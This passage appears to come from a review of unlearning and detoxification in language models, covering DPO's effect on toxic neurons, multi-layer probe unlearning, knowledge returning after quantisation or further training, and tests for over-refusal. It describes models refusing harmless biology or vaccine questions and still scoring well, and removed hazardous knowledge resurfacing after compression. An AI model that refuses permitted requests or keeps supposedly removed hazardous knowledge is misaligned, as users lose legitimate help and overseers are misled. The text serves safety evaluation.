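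*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* tested how much of DPO's effect comes from toxic neurons by setting the activations of the 256 most toxic ones in each original model to their values after DPO. This reproduced 24% of the effect in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral-7B and only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. DPO had changed activations slightly throughout the network. Just over half of the neurons pushed less towards toxicity than before and the rest pushed more, which left a net reduction. Removing a few toxic neurons is therefore unlikely to detoxify a current model.

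Atil and colleagues tried to weaken the internal toxicity signal itself. RMU-style training at a single layer had barely reduced toxicity. They instead trained a separate probe at each of several layers, because the directions that represented toxicity at different layers often had a cosine similarity below 0.5. For toxic text $x$, let $h_i(x)$ be the activations at layer $i$ for the last token and $w_i$ the direction found by that layer's probe. Their forget loss is

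$$\ell_{\text{forget}}(x) = \sum_{i \in I} \big(h_i(x)\cdot w_i\big)^2$$

where $I$ is the set of chosen layers. The loss is zero when the activations are perpendicular to the toxic direction at every chosen layer.

The forget set was the toxic half of ParaDetox, and the main experiments used nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the network. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, changing one or two layers had little effect, while three or more worked better on average. Middle and late layers were the most useful.

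The table shows a combined score, $(1-\text{toxicity}) \times (\text{MMLU}-0.25)/0.75$, where higher is better. The second factor is zero for a model that guesses at random.

| Model | Before | RMU | Multi-layer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The multi-layer method had the best combined score on every model, but only Llama improved by much. Atil and colleagues say that toxicity improved most in Llama and Mistral. Mistral's combined score rose by only 0.02, so the model probably lost some general knowledge.

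Their separate objective for hazardous knowledge did best on the other three models but scored 0.00 on Llama. Under their formula, a zero means Llama's MMLU score fell to the level of guessing or below.

A lower toxicity score does not show whether the multi-layer method removed the signal or moved it. The probe directions come from the original model, so training could reduce the loss by making the model represent toxicity in a different direction. A developer could check by training new probes on the changed model. If the new probes still separate toxic from harmless text easily, the model still represents the difference. That may be desirable if the model also has to recognise abuse, so developers need to test what it writes separately from what it can recognise.

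### Recovery after compression

Developers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, which saves memory. This can partly undo unlearning. Let $A_0$ be the original model's score on the forgotten material, $A_1$ its score after unlearning and $A_2$ its score after compression or further training. The share of the lost performance that returns is

$$R = \frac{A_2 - A_1}{A_0 - A_1}$$

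Ranjan and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B, using factual questions from the TOFU benchmark. Their method, FOM-UL, changes only layers where the gradient is large for the forget set compared with the retain set. SURE is an earlier method designed to withstand compression, ReLearn fine-tunes the model on new data, and LUNAR redirects its activations. The table shows how much of the forget set the model still reproduces, on a scale from 0 to 100. The original model scored 58.0. The last column applies the formula to the 4-bit results.

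| Method | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain set | 42.4 | 53.2 | 59.4 | 109% |
| ReLearn | 50.4 | 56.2 | 58.0 | 100% |
| LUNAR | 12.8 | 31.4 | 38.8 | 58% |
| NPO with retain set | 20.6 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 43% |
| FOM-UL | 12.4 | 20.4 | 24.4 | 26% |
| SURE with NPO | 16.0 | 20.6 | 24.2 | 20% |

Gradient ascent and ReLearn caused little forgetting, and compression reversed all of it. LUNAR performed almost as well as FOM-UL at full precision but much worse at 4 bits. SURE with NPO matched FOM-UL at 4 bits, although Ranjan and colleagues say that FOM-UL resists compression better than its rivals. FOM-UL's score on the material it was meant to keep also fell, from 29.0 to 20.4.

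The original Llama has identical scores on all four datasets in the study, which is very unlikely for such different material. Two measures of memorisation also match to the last digit in nearly every row for this model. Some values may therefore be copying errors, and an independent team should repeat the test before anyone relies on the exact percentages.

The usual explanation is rounding. Suppose compressed weights must be multiples of 0.1, and unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both round to 0.5, so the change disappears. If unlearning had moved the weight to 0.58, it would round to 0.6 and the change would survive. Methods that make larger changes to fewer weights therefore have an advantage.

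Rounding is probably not the whole explanation. If the original weights are spread evenly between multiples of 0.1, adding 0.02 to each makes about a fifth of them round to the next multiple. Those weights each move by 0.1, so the average change is still 0.02. Compression therefore replaces many small changes with fewer, larger ones, and this uneven pattern may no longer suppress the forgotten text.

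### Recovery after further training

Further training can also restore knowledge, but if the new training text contains the answers, a rising score may only show that the model is learning them afresh. A better test is to train the model on some facts from the forgotten field and ask it about others. If it can answer those too, it probably still held the knowledge. A model that never learned the material, such as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, is also a useful comparison.

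Researchers have only partly separated the forget set's effect on recovery from the algorithm's. Ranjan and colleagues compared algorithms on the same data and showed that the choice of algorithm affects recovery. Wang and colleagues kept the algorithm fixed and masked, rewrote or watermarked the forget set, but they measured how well the models forgot, not how much returned later.

Their experiment on the Harry Potter books nevertheless shows how unlearning with a forget set can leave traces that ordinary tests miss. They used NPO on a 7-billion-parameter model that could reproduce passages from the books almost perfectly, scoring 99.8 out of 100. After unlearning, the score was close to zero with every version of the forget set. A privacy test, which measures whether the model still treats the forgotten text differently from text outside its training data, gave a different result. The ideal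 score on this test is zero.

| Forget set | Reproduces passages | Privacy score | Knowledge to be kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 99.8 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Original text | 0.0 | −42.1 | 57.2 |
| 30% of tokens masked | 0.1 | −49.4 | 55.3 |
| Rewritten text | 0.1 | −53.4 | 50.7 |

With the rewritten text, the model no longer reproduced the passages, but the privacy score hardly changed. Rewriting also did more damage to the knowledge the model was supposed to keep. Wang and colleagues describe the suppression of privacy leakage as strong, but these scores do not support that description.

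Pal and colleagues found that knowledge sometimes returned more readily after unlearning with a small sample. This result comes closest to isolating the effect of the data on recovery, but we can infer little from it about generated text because all their samples came from the same expert-selected articles. A fuller experiment would combine several kinds of forget set with several algorithms, bring every model to the same level of forgetting, and then give each the same further training.

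### Harmless requests on sensitive subjects

A model that refuses every question about biology will pass a test of hazardous knowledge. Suppose another model fails to answer 95% of hazardous questions, 2% of ordinary ones, and 60% of harmless questions about vaccines and laboratory safety. Its unlearning would look excellent if the test left out the vaccine and laboratory safety questions.

To test for over-refusal, a developer can match each harmful request with a harmless one that uses much of the same vocabulary. For biology, the harmless requests might come from students and nurses. For toxicity, they might include requests for help reporting harassment, the history of a slur, or a harsh but fair review. The developer should also run the same requests on the original model to see which failures are new.

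Human raters, or a language model whose judgments people have checked, should decide whether each answer is useful, because refusal counts and toxicity scores can miss useless answers. When Wang and colleagues gave their unlearned models the start of a passage about vaccine delivery, the models produced mostly symbols and line breaks. A program that searches for phrases such as "I can't help" would not count this as a refusal. Toxicity scores would miss both gibberish and refusals, since neither is abusive.

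Detoxified models also need a test of whether they can still recognise toxicity. This is especially important for Atil and colleagues' method, because their loss changes how the model represents toxic text that it reads, so the model might learn to treat abuse as harmless. They measured retained ability only with MMLU, which would not detect this. A developer could have the model rank toxic and harmless sentences by toxicity before and after training. The sentences could include veiled hate, quoted abuse and harmless uses of offensive words.

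Detoxification can also make a model less useful for particular groups of speakers. The multilingual survey warns that it can suppress legitimate dialect, mixed-language text and discussion of identity. The GemDetox researchers found that their system produced an unusually large number of nonsensical rewrites in Amharic. Such losses hardly affect an average dominated by English, so developers should report results for each language and dialect separately and have its speakers judge the output.

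General ability tests are little help when a model already scores close to guessing. Before DPO, BLOOM-7B scored 27–29% on MMLU when Li and colleagues tested it in four languages. For Aya-23, measuring the variety of the text was more informative: its score for distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.78 to 0.66 after DPO.

The table matches common faults in toxic data and retain sets to the tests most likely to reveal them.

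| Fault in the data | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|
| One classifier chose the examples | An independent classifier, plus human ratings of both high- and low-scoring output |
| Some harms, groups or wordings are missing | Prompts about harms and groups left out of training, and paraphrased questions |
| All examples are in one language | Prompts written by native speakers, with a starting score for each language |
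| The forget set covers too few facts | Questions on omitted topics, before and after further training on other facts |
| Rewriting has weakened the forget set | Privacy tests and recovery after compression, compared with the original text |
| The retain set lacks harmless text on sensitive subjects | Harmless requests that share vocabulary with harmful ones |
| Harmless text carries a toxic label | Tests of toxicity detection and of writing in dialects or about minorities |
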